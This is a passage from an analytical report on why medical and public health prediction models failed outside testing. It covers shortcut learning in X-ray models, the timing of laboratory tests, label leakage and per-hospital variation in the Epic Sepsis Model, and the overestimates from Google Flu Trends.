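Once the two groups had similar patients, scanners and orders, the model was no better than guessing (95% confidence interval for AUROC 0.46 to 0.58). A model that detects the broken bone itself should still do better than that, although matching may make the test unfairly hard, since patients with similar symptoms and equally urgent scans may be harder to tell apart. Badgeley and colleagues applied a similar test to a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. This test was less strict because fewer variables were available to match on, but the result suggests that reliance on shortcuts is avoidable.

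### The timing of laboratory tests

Hospital records without images have the same weakness, because they contain only what doctors decided to measure. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For each kind of test, they compared how well the result and the timing predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 kinds of test, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. The timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of these (68%).

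Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived for three years, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried, so the time of a test reflects their judgement about the patient. For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was significantly associated with survival, regardless of the result.

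The study used simple models to compare the two kinds of information, not to guide patient care. Agniel and colleagues warned that a model built for clinical use on such features might work only at those two hospitals and would need updating as routines changed. If a hospital began to run routine blood tests at 4 a.m., the hour of a test would become much less informative. That scheduling change would cause a concept shift even though the patients were no different. Treatment orders, which the Epic Sepsis Model used as inputs, also depend on doctors' judgement.

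The timing of tests can mislead researchers as well as models. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes an apparent daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that arose at least partly because staff tested sicker patients more often.

### COVID-19 models trained on mismatched sources

In early 2020, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, so many developers took their positive images from a public collection gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images from older hospital archives. This is the extreme case of the two-hospital example, where a model can get a perfect score of 1 by recognising where each image came from.

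DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way published models had been trained, using 408 positive images from the public collection and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the others showed a similar loss, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and an earlier period, which may have left enough of a difference for the networks to exploit.

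Simpler networks had the same problem. It also persisted when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image, so differing definitions of "positive" were not the main cause. Maps of the regions that most influenced each prediction often highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

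The networks had probably also learned some real signs of disease. When the team trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive, it changed the markers but also clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 does.

An external test does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in new hospitals too, so a model could keep using these cues there. Zech and colleagues describe how a model can find many collapsed lungs by detecting the chest drains used to treat them. This might work in every hospital, yet the model could still miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who still need a diagnosis.

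The wider literature had similar faults. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, screened 2,212 papers on COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans and reviewed the 61 that were relevant and adequately documented. They judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use. Forty-seven of the papers reported only internal validation. Sixteen used a set of pneumonia images from children aged one to five as a comparison group, so a model could separate many of the cases by telling adults from children. Some public datasets were repackaged mixtures of others, so developers could unknowingly test a model on its own training images, as happened in one paper that claimed external validation.

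Few if any patients seem to have been diagnosed this way. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals relied on laboratory tests for COVID-19. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. The pneumonia and hip fracture networks were built as experiments. These cases are therefore good evidence that internal validation can overstate accuracy, but not that patients were harmed.

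### Remedies and their results

Training a model on data from more hospitals can itself create the correlation between hospital and disease that misleads it. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models for nine diagnostic labels on chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, then added a second and tested on both. They divided the test patients into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded accuracy in the group where the model did worst. Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 43% of 108 comparisons. In most of those cases, accuracy rose for patients whom the hospital alone would classify correctly and fell for the rest, as one would expect if the models were using the hospital as a shortcut.

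Adding images from a second hospital nearly always helped models detect enlarged hearts, which are relatively easy to see, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia. Discarding images until both hospitals had the same disease rate often helped but sometimes hurt. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the threshold for an alarm, so some of the losses may have occurred because the models predicted lower risks, not because they ranked patients less accurately.

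Another approach is to train the model to discard information about the site. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, first trained a network on unlabelled X-rays from two hospitals and then fitted a simple pneumonia classifier on top. This raised the AUROC on a third dataset from 0.674 to 0.780. They then penalised the network for features that revealed the hospital. A separate classifier could still identify the hospital from those features 85% of the time, down from 99%, and the pneumonia AUROC did not improve, averaging 0.724 and varying much more between training runs. The third dataset is a weak stand-in for a new hospital, because its organisers drew the images from the same NIH archive that supplied part of the training data. The experiment is more useful as a warning that removing site information may also remove information about the disease. When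 all positives come from one source and all negatives from another, site information and disease information cannot be separated.

Models that analyse tissue slides can also learn differences between hospitals. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, and adapt it to their own task. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found only one such model, Virchow2, in which the 50 slides treated as most similar to a given slide matched it more often by cancer type than by medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later analysis of 20 models, in which accuracy still dropped between centres after researchers evened out the slides' colours and statistically adjusted the models' features for each centre.

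However, a model that contains information about the site does not necessarily use it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site where a brain scan was taken can be recovered from a network's output even before the network is pretrained. A classifier that recognises the hospital shows that a shortcut is available, but researchers need a test such as Badgeley's matched groups or DeGrave's swapped markers to find out whether a model relies on it.

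The easiest check is to report the score separately for each hospital, and for each scanner or ward where there is enough data. This would have replaced Zech's 0.931 with 0.805 and 0.733. It removes the credit a model gets for telling hospitals apart, though it does not repair the model.

Better data collection addresses the cause. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and his co-author Janizek recommended that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases. They had found that changing the data mattered much more than changing the design of the network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this. It tested four COVID-19 datasets with classifiers built to detect only particular shortcuts. In COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, positive and negative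 images differed in sharpness and contrast. They did not in the three datasets curated by medical professionals, although those could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

A hospital may sometimes want a model to keep using local shortcuts. In Badgeley's study, a model that combined the X-ray with patient traits had an AUROC of 0.86, and adding process features raised it to 0.91. That gain is real for a hospital that uses the model on its own patients and keeps the same routines. But a doctor who already knows that the patient fell and needs an urgent scan may count that evidence twice, because the model's score reflects it too. Measuring how much a model's performance depends on such features helps a hospital judge how much it could lose when its routines change. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* does this for the pattern of testing in its data.

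### Warnings visible beforehand

The clearest warning was that positive and negative images came from different sources. The developers of the COVID-19 models knew this when they assembled their data, and readers could see it in their dataset descriptions. Zech and colleagues had published their results in November 2018, more than a year before the pandemic. Roberts and colleagues report that during 2020 another team blanked out the lungs in several of the public image sets and could still identify an image's source with an AUROC of at least 0.92.

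A gap between pooled and within-hospital scores was just as easy to find, but only for people who had the predictions and knew which hospital each image came from, usually the developers. Even Zech's team scored the rule that ignores the images only after outside reviewers had commented on the analysis.

A model could predict the site from the image, but this was the weakest of the three warnings because it is true of most medical images and does not show how much accuracy is at risk. It mattered at Mount Sinai and NIH because their pneumonia rates differed almost thirtyfold, a figure available before anyone trained a model.

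## The Epic Sepsis Model: predictions that followed the doctors

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids can save lives. Unlike the research models for pneumonia and hip fracture, the Epic model went into daily use at hundreds of American hospitals. It is part of Epic Systems' electronic health record software, which serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to a company figure in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024).

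The first signs of sepsis are vague, so an alarm is most useful before a doctor suspects it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether version 1 of the model could warn that early. At one hospital, its AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction during a patient's stay, but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions from before doctors began to act.

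### How version 1 worked

Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is an input, such as the patient's temperature, and each b is its weight. The penalty keeps the weights small during training to limit overfitting. Epic fitted the model to pooled records from three health care organisations. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. The software recalculates the score, which runs from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8.

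The model's inputs include antibiotic orders, which are process features because they record a doctor's decision rather than the patient's condition. The real weights are proprietary, but suppose the weight for an antibiotic order is 1.1. When a doctor enters the order, the odds of sepsis in the formula triple, because e^1.1 is about 3. A patient's score of 3 rises to about 8.5 and sets off an alert, although the patient's condition has not changed. The higher score may well be accurate, since doctors prescribe antibiotics to people they think have infections, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

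### The Michigan study and Epic's reply

In 2021, a University of Michigan team published a validation of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, as Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) note in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

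With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%). Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it flagged correctly. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received them in time, or about one for every 38 hospitalisations flagged.

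Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported Epic's objection that the hospital had set the threshold too low. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases. Raising the threshold would not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Michigan's choice of 6 was within Epic's suggested range.

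The disagreement about definitions matters more. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point during a stay, but not when it began. The Michigan team used clinical criteria that identify when sepsis began, and it counted only scores from before then. The model has generally had better results in studies that used billing codes. Bennett's team found an AUROC of 0.73 in Colorado, and another study found 0.83.

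As evidence that its alerts help patients, Epic also cited a 44% reduction in the odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics that arrived about 40 minutes sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The mortality figure comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes that study as prone to bias. The study identified sepsis by billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis can lead staff to diagnose more of the mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if nobody's treatment has improved.

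MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported from a randomised trial that emergency patients received antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. An alert could speed up treatment even if the doctor already suspects sepsis, for example by reminding staff to give a drug or by notifying the pharmacist, who also received the alerts in the MetroHealth trial. These findings are therefore compatible with a model that seldom detects sepsis before doctors do.

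### Scores before and after the doctor's suspicion

A sepsis patient often receives tests and treatment before meeting the formal criteria for the disease. The following timeline is invented, but the sequence is typical. Lactate, a substance in the blood, rises when tissues receive too little oxygen, and a blood culture tests for bacteria.

| Time | Event | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | The patient arrives with a fever | 2 |
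| 10:00 | The patient looks slightly worse | 4 |
| 10:10 | A doctor suspects infection and orders a lactate test and blood cultures | 4 |
| 10:30 | The software recalculates the score | 9 |
| 11:00 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 9 |
| 11:20 | The software recalculates the score | 15 |
| 12:00 | The patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 15 |
| 16:00 | The patient is in intensive care | 45 |

With a threshold of 6, the alert appears at 10:30. An evaluation that measures the time between the alert and when the patient meets the sepsis criteria would count this as a warning 90 minutes in advance, but the doctor had acted 20 minutes before the alert.

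The AUROC has the same problem. Researchers usually rank hospitalisations by their highest score up to some cut-off time. Suppose another patient never develops sepsis and has a highest score of 7. The sepsis patient ranks above this patient if the researchers count scores up to discharge (45 to 7) or until the sepsis patient meets the criteria (15 to 7), but below if they stop at the doctor's first order (4 to 7).

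Kamran and colleagues made these three comparisons for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or blood cultures as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
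| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The final PPV is close to 4.9%, the share of all hospitalisations with sepsis. Doctors could therefore learn almost nothing from an alert at that stage about whether the patient would develop sepsis.

This is label leakage. The model and the hospital were the same in all three rows, and the AUROC fell only because the researchers excluded predictions that came too late to be useful. It fell from 0.87 to 0.62 when they excluded scores from after the onset of sepsis, which reflect the effects of the illness and its treatment. It fell further, to 0.47, when they also excluded scores that could reflect the doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

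Antibiotics, tests and fluids did not affect the results equally. The AUROC was 0.61 when the team counted only predictions made before the first order for fluids, almost the same as for all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. It was 0.53 when they counted only predictions made before the first blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis.

Leakage through orders probably does not explain the whole fall to 0.47, because any model has less information early in a hospital stay. Sepsis patients' records contained a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when the patients met the sepsis criteria. To see how much this mattered, the team built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 is more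 than half the 0.15 drop for Epic's model, so more than half of Epic's drop might have occurred without any orders among the inputs. Predicting sepsis before doctors suspect it is hard, and a test that includes later predictions makes it look easier than it is.

### Differences between hospitals

A larger 2023 study by Lyons and colleagues covered more than 800,000 hospitalisations at nine hospitals in one network. Patel's team obtained the results for each hospital, and the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis occurred in about 12% of hospitalisations at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs, and in 4% and 5% at the two with the highest.

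Label shift alone would not have lowered the AUROC. Hospitals with a lot of sepsis probably also treat many patients who are seriously ill for other reasons. These patients have fevers, fast pulses and abnormal blood tests that look like sepsis, so the model has more trouble telling them apart from patients who have it.

Patel's team combined these nine results with the two Michigan studies and estimated an average AUROC of 0.65. All 11 results were below Epic's reported range. The review did not include the more favourable studies that used billing codes.

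*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two Houston emergency departments during 2023. Timing was again the main weakness. Sepsis occurred in 5,433 visits, and the alert appeared in 2,253 of them. In half of those 2,253, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The PPV was 7.6% when an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, and 31% when the alert could come at any time during the stay, even after onset.

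The Houston alerts were live, so they may have prompted some of the antibiotics and blood cultures that were part of the study's definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. In a study of five other hospitals, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, Epic's model was more accurate than standard checklists at its highest scores but missed more cases and detected sepsis later.

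### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Dutta and colleagues list medication administration among the inputs, so the model still uses some information about treatment.

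Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems. All four had trained it on local data and were using it to alert staff.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
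| AUROC before any sign of the doctor's suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUROCs are close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported for version 2. They hardly fall when the researchers exclude predictions made after the doctor's first order, unlike Kamran's results for version 1. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, but the comparison may slightly favor version 2 because it was the only one alerting staff. Any cultures or antibiotics they ordered in response could help a patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

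The same score means different things at different hospitals, even after local training. Epic's recommended threshold of 25 for a first evaluation would catch fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan but more than 60% at Emory. The model is also unreliable in the first hour without a complete blood count, so some patients had no usable score in time, and the study had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

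These AUROCs are not directly comparable with the 0.63 from 2021. The Michigan study covered hospitalised patients, while the new study also included emergency patients who soon went home and whose low risk is easy to recognise. In the new study, even version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

Dutta and colleagues show how much this mix of patients can affect the AUROC. They tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals around Boston, without showing the scores to staff. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home.

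In the same visits, the overall AUROC was 0.94 under the definition the US government uses for hospital quality reports and 0.85 under one designed for public health statistics. Counting only predictions made before the first antibiotic or blood culture order made little or no difference under any definition. But under Sepsis-3, counting only those made before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Version 2 therefore seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, but its advantage is smaller at the earliest stage.

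Many hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### Counting patients or predictions

Most of these AUROCs use one score per patient, usually the highest, but staff see new scores throughout a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 both per patient and per score in the same 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three Boston-area hospitals. The hospitals had not trained the model locally, and their staff could not see the scores.

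| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

An invented example shows how the two methods can give different results. The software scores two patients every hour, and a prediction of sepsis is correct if sepsis begins within the next eight hours. The first patient's score is above the threshold at hours 5 to 10 and 45 to 47, and sepsis begins at hour 48. The second patient never develops sepsis but has four scores above the threshold.

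Per patient, the model has one correct alarm and one false alarm, so its PPV is 50%. Per prediction, it has three correct alarms, at hours 45 to 47, and ten false ones, so its PPV is 3/13, or 23%. The per-patient count excludes the first patient's six early alarms because the evaluators look only at the hours just before sepsis.

Tuttle and colleagues point out that nobody could choose those hours at the time, because that requires knowing when sepsis will begin. The per-patient method also favours the model when patients without sepsis leave quickly, because they have few opportunities to trigger a false alarm. At Tufts, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it.

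Some studies find a smaller gap in AUROC. In Wong's study, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta's team found 0.84 for eight hours. The lack of local training may partly explain the lower figure at Tufts. Tuttle's team also left out the first two hours after admission and calculated a separate AUROC for each later hour before averaging them. With this method, the model's AUROC does not improve if it gives higher scores early in a stay, when sepsis is more common.

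The studies' results are much closer on false alarms. At the 12-hour horizon, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one true case, close to the 25 at Tufts. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce this burden, and Wong's team recommends doing so. But muting after a false alarm can silence a later, correct alert. When Tuttle's team simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53.

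The better unit of analysis depends on how a hospital uses the score. Per-patient results are informative if a high score puts a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, but a nurse deciding whether to respond to a current alert needs per-prediction results.

### How far the cause was a shift

The failure of version 1 was mainly a failure of testing. Kamran and colleagues could obtain an AUROC above Epic's reported range or one no better than chance from the same patients in the same hospital, depending on which predictions they counted, so the difference did not require a change in conditions. The COVID-19 pandemic later caused a jump in sepsis alerts, but it cannot explain the results of the 2021 Michigan study, whose data ended in October 2019.

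Distribution shift also played a part. The model's performance varied among the nine hospitals in Lyons's study by more than chance can explain, even though this was a single study of a single model. A model that varies this much will perform worse than expected at some hospitals, even if the original test was sound. The exact share of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures that is due to distribution shift can't be determined, because the two evaluations used different patients, defined sepsis differently and handled time differently.

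Retraining version 1 on local data would have addressed the differences between hospitals, but it would not have fixed the definition of sepsis, which depended on what doctors had recognised. Epic changed the definition, the type of model and the training data together, so version 2's better results do not show which change mattered most. Local training was probably not essential, since version 2 reached 0.86 per patient at Tufts without it.

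### Warnings visible beforehand

Epic chose the model's inputs, so it knew from the start that they included treatments. Bennett and colleagues made this public in February 2019.

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports the Michigan researchers' concern that the model's outcome labels depended on when clinicians had intervened. A model trained on such labels learns to predict what doctors will recognise, at about the time they recognise it. Epic could see this warning sign when it built the model, but outsiders had more difficulty because Epic described its evaluation in a confidential information sheet for customers. In ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021), Singh questioned how far hospitals should trust such documents.

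Every hospital could have noticed the lack of independent evidence before it turned the model on. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model in 2021, when the Michigan team wrote that no independent validations had appeared. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* quotes the passage. The Colorado evaluation had been public for two years by then, but one of its authors worked for Epic.

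That evaluation nevertheless contained the clearest early sign of trouble. Using records from June to October 2017, Bennett's team found that the score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff drew blood for the first lactate test. They suggested that part of the delay was because the model did not run in emergency departments or on every ward. Any hospital with the model could have made the same comparison by checking in its own records whether the first alert came before or after the first order.

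## Google Flu Trends: search terms that stopped tracking influenza

Google Flu Trends estimated current influenza levels from Google searches. Google launched it in the United States in November 2008, had extended it to 28 countries by 2011, and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. In the original test, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with official figures. The model then missed the first wave of the 2009 influenza pandemic, and a revised version overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. The model relied on a link between searches and illness that changed after the test.

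### How the model worked

Each week the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from a network of doctors and clinics on the share of visits for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. At the time, the figures came out one to two weeks late, and Google wanted to estimate the same percentage within about a day. Forecasters call this nowcasting, because it estimates a present value that has not been reported yet.

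Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States. They calculated each query's weekly share of all searches in each of nine regions, then measured how closely each query followed the CDC's percentage in weeks left out of the fit. Testing every query separately required 450 million small models. They ranked the queries by their average correlation, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means they have no linear relation. They then added up the searches for the top-ranked queries and found that the total worked best with 45 of them.

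The final model has a single input:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and ε is the error. Logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds. The team fitted β₀ and β₁ to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions). It held out the latest 42 weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, as a final test. The average correlation was 0.90 in the fitted weeks and 0.97 in the held-out weeks.

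If β₁ is 1 and the 45 queries go from 1% to 2% of all searches, the estimated odds of an influenza visit roughly double, so an estimate of 2% rises to about 4%. The estimate rises by the same amount whether the extra searches come from sick people or from healthy people who have just watched the news.

### A test made up of winters

The CDC published no figures for weeks outside the influenza season, so Ginsberg's team left those weeks out. They fitted and tested the model only on ordinary seasons between 2003 and 2008. A query unrelated to illness could match the CDC's figures because it became popular every winter, and it would match the held-out winter just as well.

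Many queries that closely matched the flu data were unrelated to influenza. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best matches, and the model's accuracy fell steeply when the Google Flu Trends team added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". Of the 55 queries ranked just below the chosen 45, 19 had nothing to do with influenza, and those 19 made up more than half of the 55 queries' search volume.

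Critics later said Google had removed such terms by hand, but according to Ginsberg and colleagues, the cutoff at 45 queries was automatic and all 45 concerned illness. Even a medical query can be a shortcut feature, because people look up bronchitis, strep throat and cough medicine more in winter regardless of how much influenza is circulating.

With so many candidates, accidental matches were also likely. If only one unrelated query in 100,000 happened to follow the official figures, 50 million candidates would include 500 such queries. The 1,152 data points were less of a safeguard than the same number of independent points would have been, because all nine regions shared the same four winters. However, the team favoured queries that also matched the differences between regions, which is less likely to happen by chance.

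Testing on the held-out season could have caught a query that had matched earlier winters by luck, but not one that tracked winter itself rather than influenza. To catch the second kind, the team would have needed data from an influenza outbreak outside winter or from a winter with little influenza.

### The 2009 pandemic

A few months after the launch, influenza spread outside the winter. A new virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", moved through the United States in the spring of 2009 and caused a much larger wave in the autumn. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), written by researchers at Google and the CDC, compared the original model's estimates with the CDC's figures. It measured the errors by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.

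| | Before the pandemic | First wave (March–August 2009) | Second wave (August–December 2009) | Both waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Root mean square error (percentage points) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The model's estimates hardly followed the disease when the new virus first appeared, but their correlation with illness over both waves together was as high as before the pandemic. The overall correlation did not reveal the early failure because illness varied much less in the summer than in the autumn, so the first wave had little influence on it.

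The errors in percentage points were largest in the second wave, when the correlation was high. The estimates rose and fell at the right times but were much too low. Correlation does not measure this kind of error. For example, estimates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 2% have a correlation of 1 with official figures of 2%, 4%, 8% and 4%. On average, the original model was 1.4 percentage points too low during the pandemic, more than five times its average error in the six earlier seasons.

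Cook and colleagues also excluded the weeks of 27 April and 3 May 2009 from these calculations because of the enormous news coverage. Americans first learned of the outbreak in those weeks, so the published figures do not cover the model's performance when a quick estimate was most valuable.

In September 2009, Google replaced the original model with one fitted to data that included the first wave. The number of queries rose from about 40 to about 160, and their subjects changed almost completely. The table gives the share of total search volume for some categories in each model.

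| Category | Example | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications of influenza | "pnumonia" (misspelled) | 42% | 6% |
| Related diseases | "strep throat" | 16% | under 1% |
| Antibiotics | "amoxicillin" | 12% | 0% |
| Specific symptoms | "fever" | 6% | 39% |
| General symptoms | "early signs of the flu" | 2% | 30% |

Most of the search volume in the original model came from queries about complications, other diseases and antibiotics, and only 2% came from queries containing the word "flu". During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track doctor visits closely, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were much less frequent than usual relative to those visits. This was a concept shift, because the same search volume now corresponded to more illness.

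But the choice of queries was only part of the problem. Cook's team built a separate model from each query category, and all but one gave estimates that were too low. People may use different search terms when they fall ill in summer. They may also have gone to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the outbreak, which would raise the official figure even if infections had not increased. This second explanation fits the autumn less well, because the model's errors were larger then even though sick people were apparently slower to seek care.

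The revised model had a correlation of 0.95 with official figures in the first wave, but Google had fitted it to data from those weeks. The second wave was a better test because most of it came after the fitting data ended, and the correlation there was 0.99. Searches for specific symptoms fell from 39% of the volume before the pandemic to 20% in the second wave, while searches for names of the disease rose from 3% to 8%. The total stayed accurate because changes in different directions largely cancelled out, but they might not do so again.

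Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, added up the illness above the normal level for the time of year and found that the original model's estimates for the first wave were 30 to 40 times too low. Yet they calculated that a straight line through Google's estimates explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the national figures, whereas Cook's team had found a correlation of only 0.29. The results probably differ because Olson's team included the two weeks of heavy news coverage and left out most of April. Since the choice of a few weeks can change the correlation this much, it is a poor basis for judging a warning system.

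### Two years of overestimates

The revised model did fairly well in 2010–11. From August 2011 onward, it was nearly always too high. It overshot the official level by more than 50% at times in the winter of 2011–12, and by more than 100% in the following winter. Olson's figures for the spring of 2009 and the winter of 2012–13 show that the model failed in opposite directions:

| | Official peak | Google's peak | Google's excess illness as a share of the official excess | Variation explained |
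|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, spring 2009 (original model) | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% | 91% |
| New York City, spring 2009 (original model) | 14.3% | 1.4% | 2% | 78% |
| United States, 2012–13 (revised model) | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% | 90% |
| New York City, 2012–13 (revised model) | 5.9% | 12.7% | 296% | 94% |

The New York comparison for 2009 is somewhat unfair to Google, because it compares estimates for the whole state with visits to the city's emergency departments. The national figures do not have this problem. In 2012–13, Google's estimates were so high that they also crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the official figures did.

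### Explanations for the overestimates

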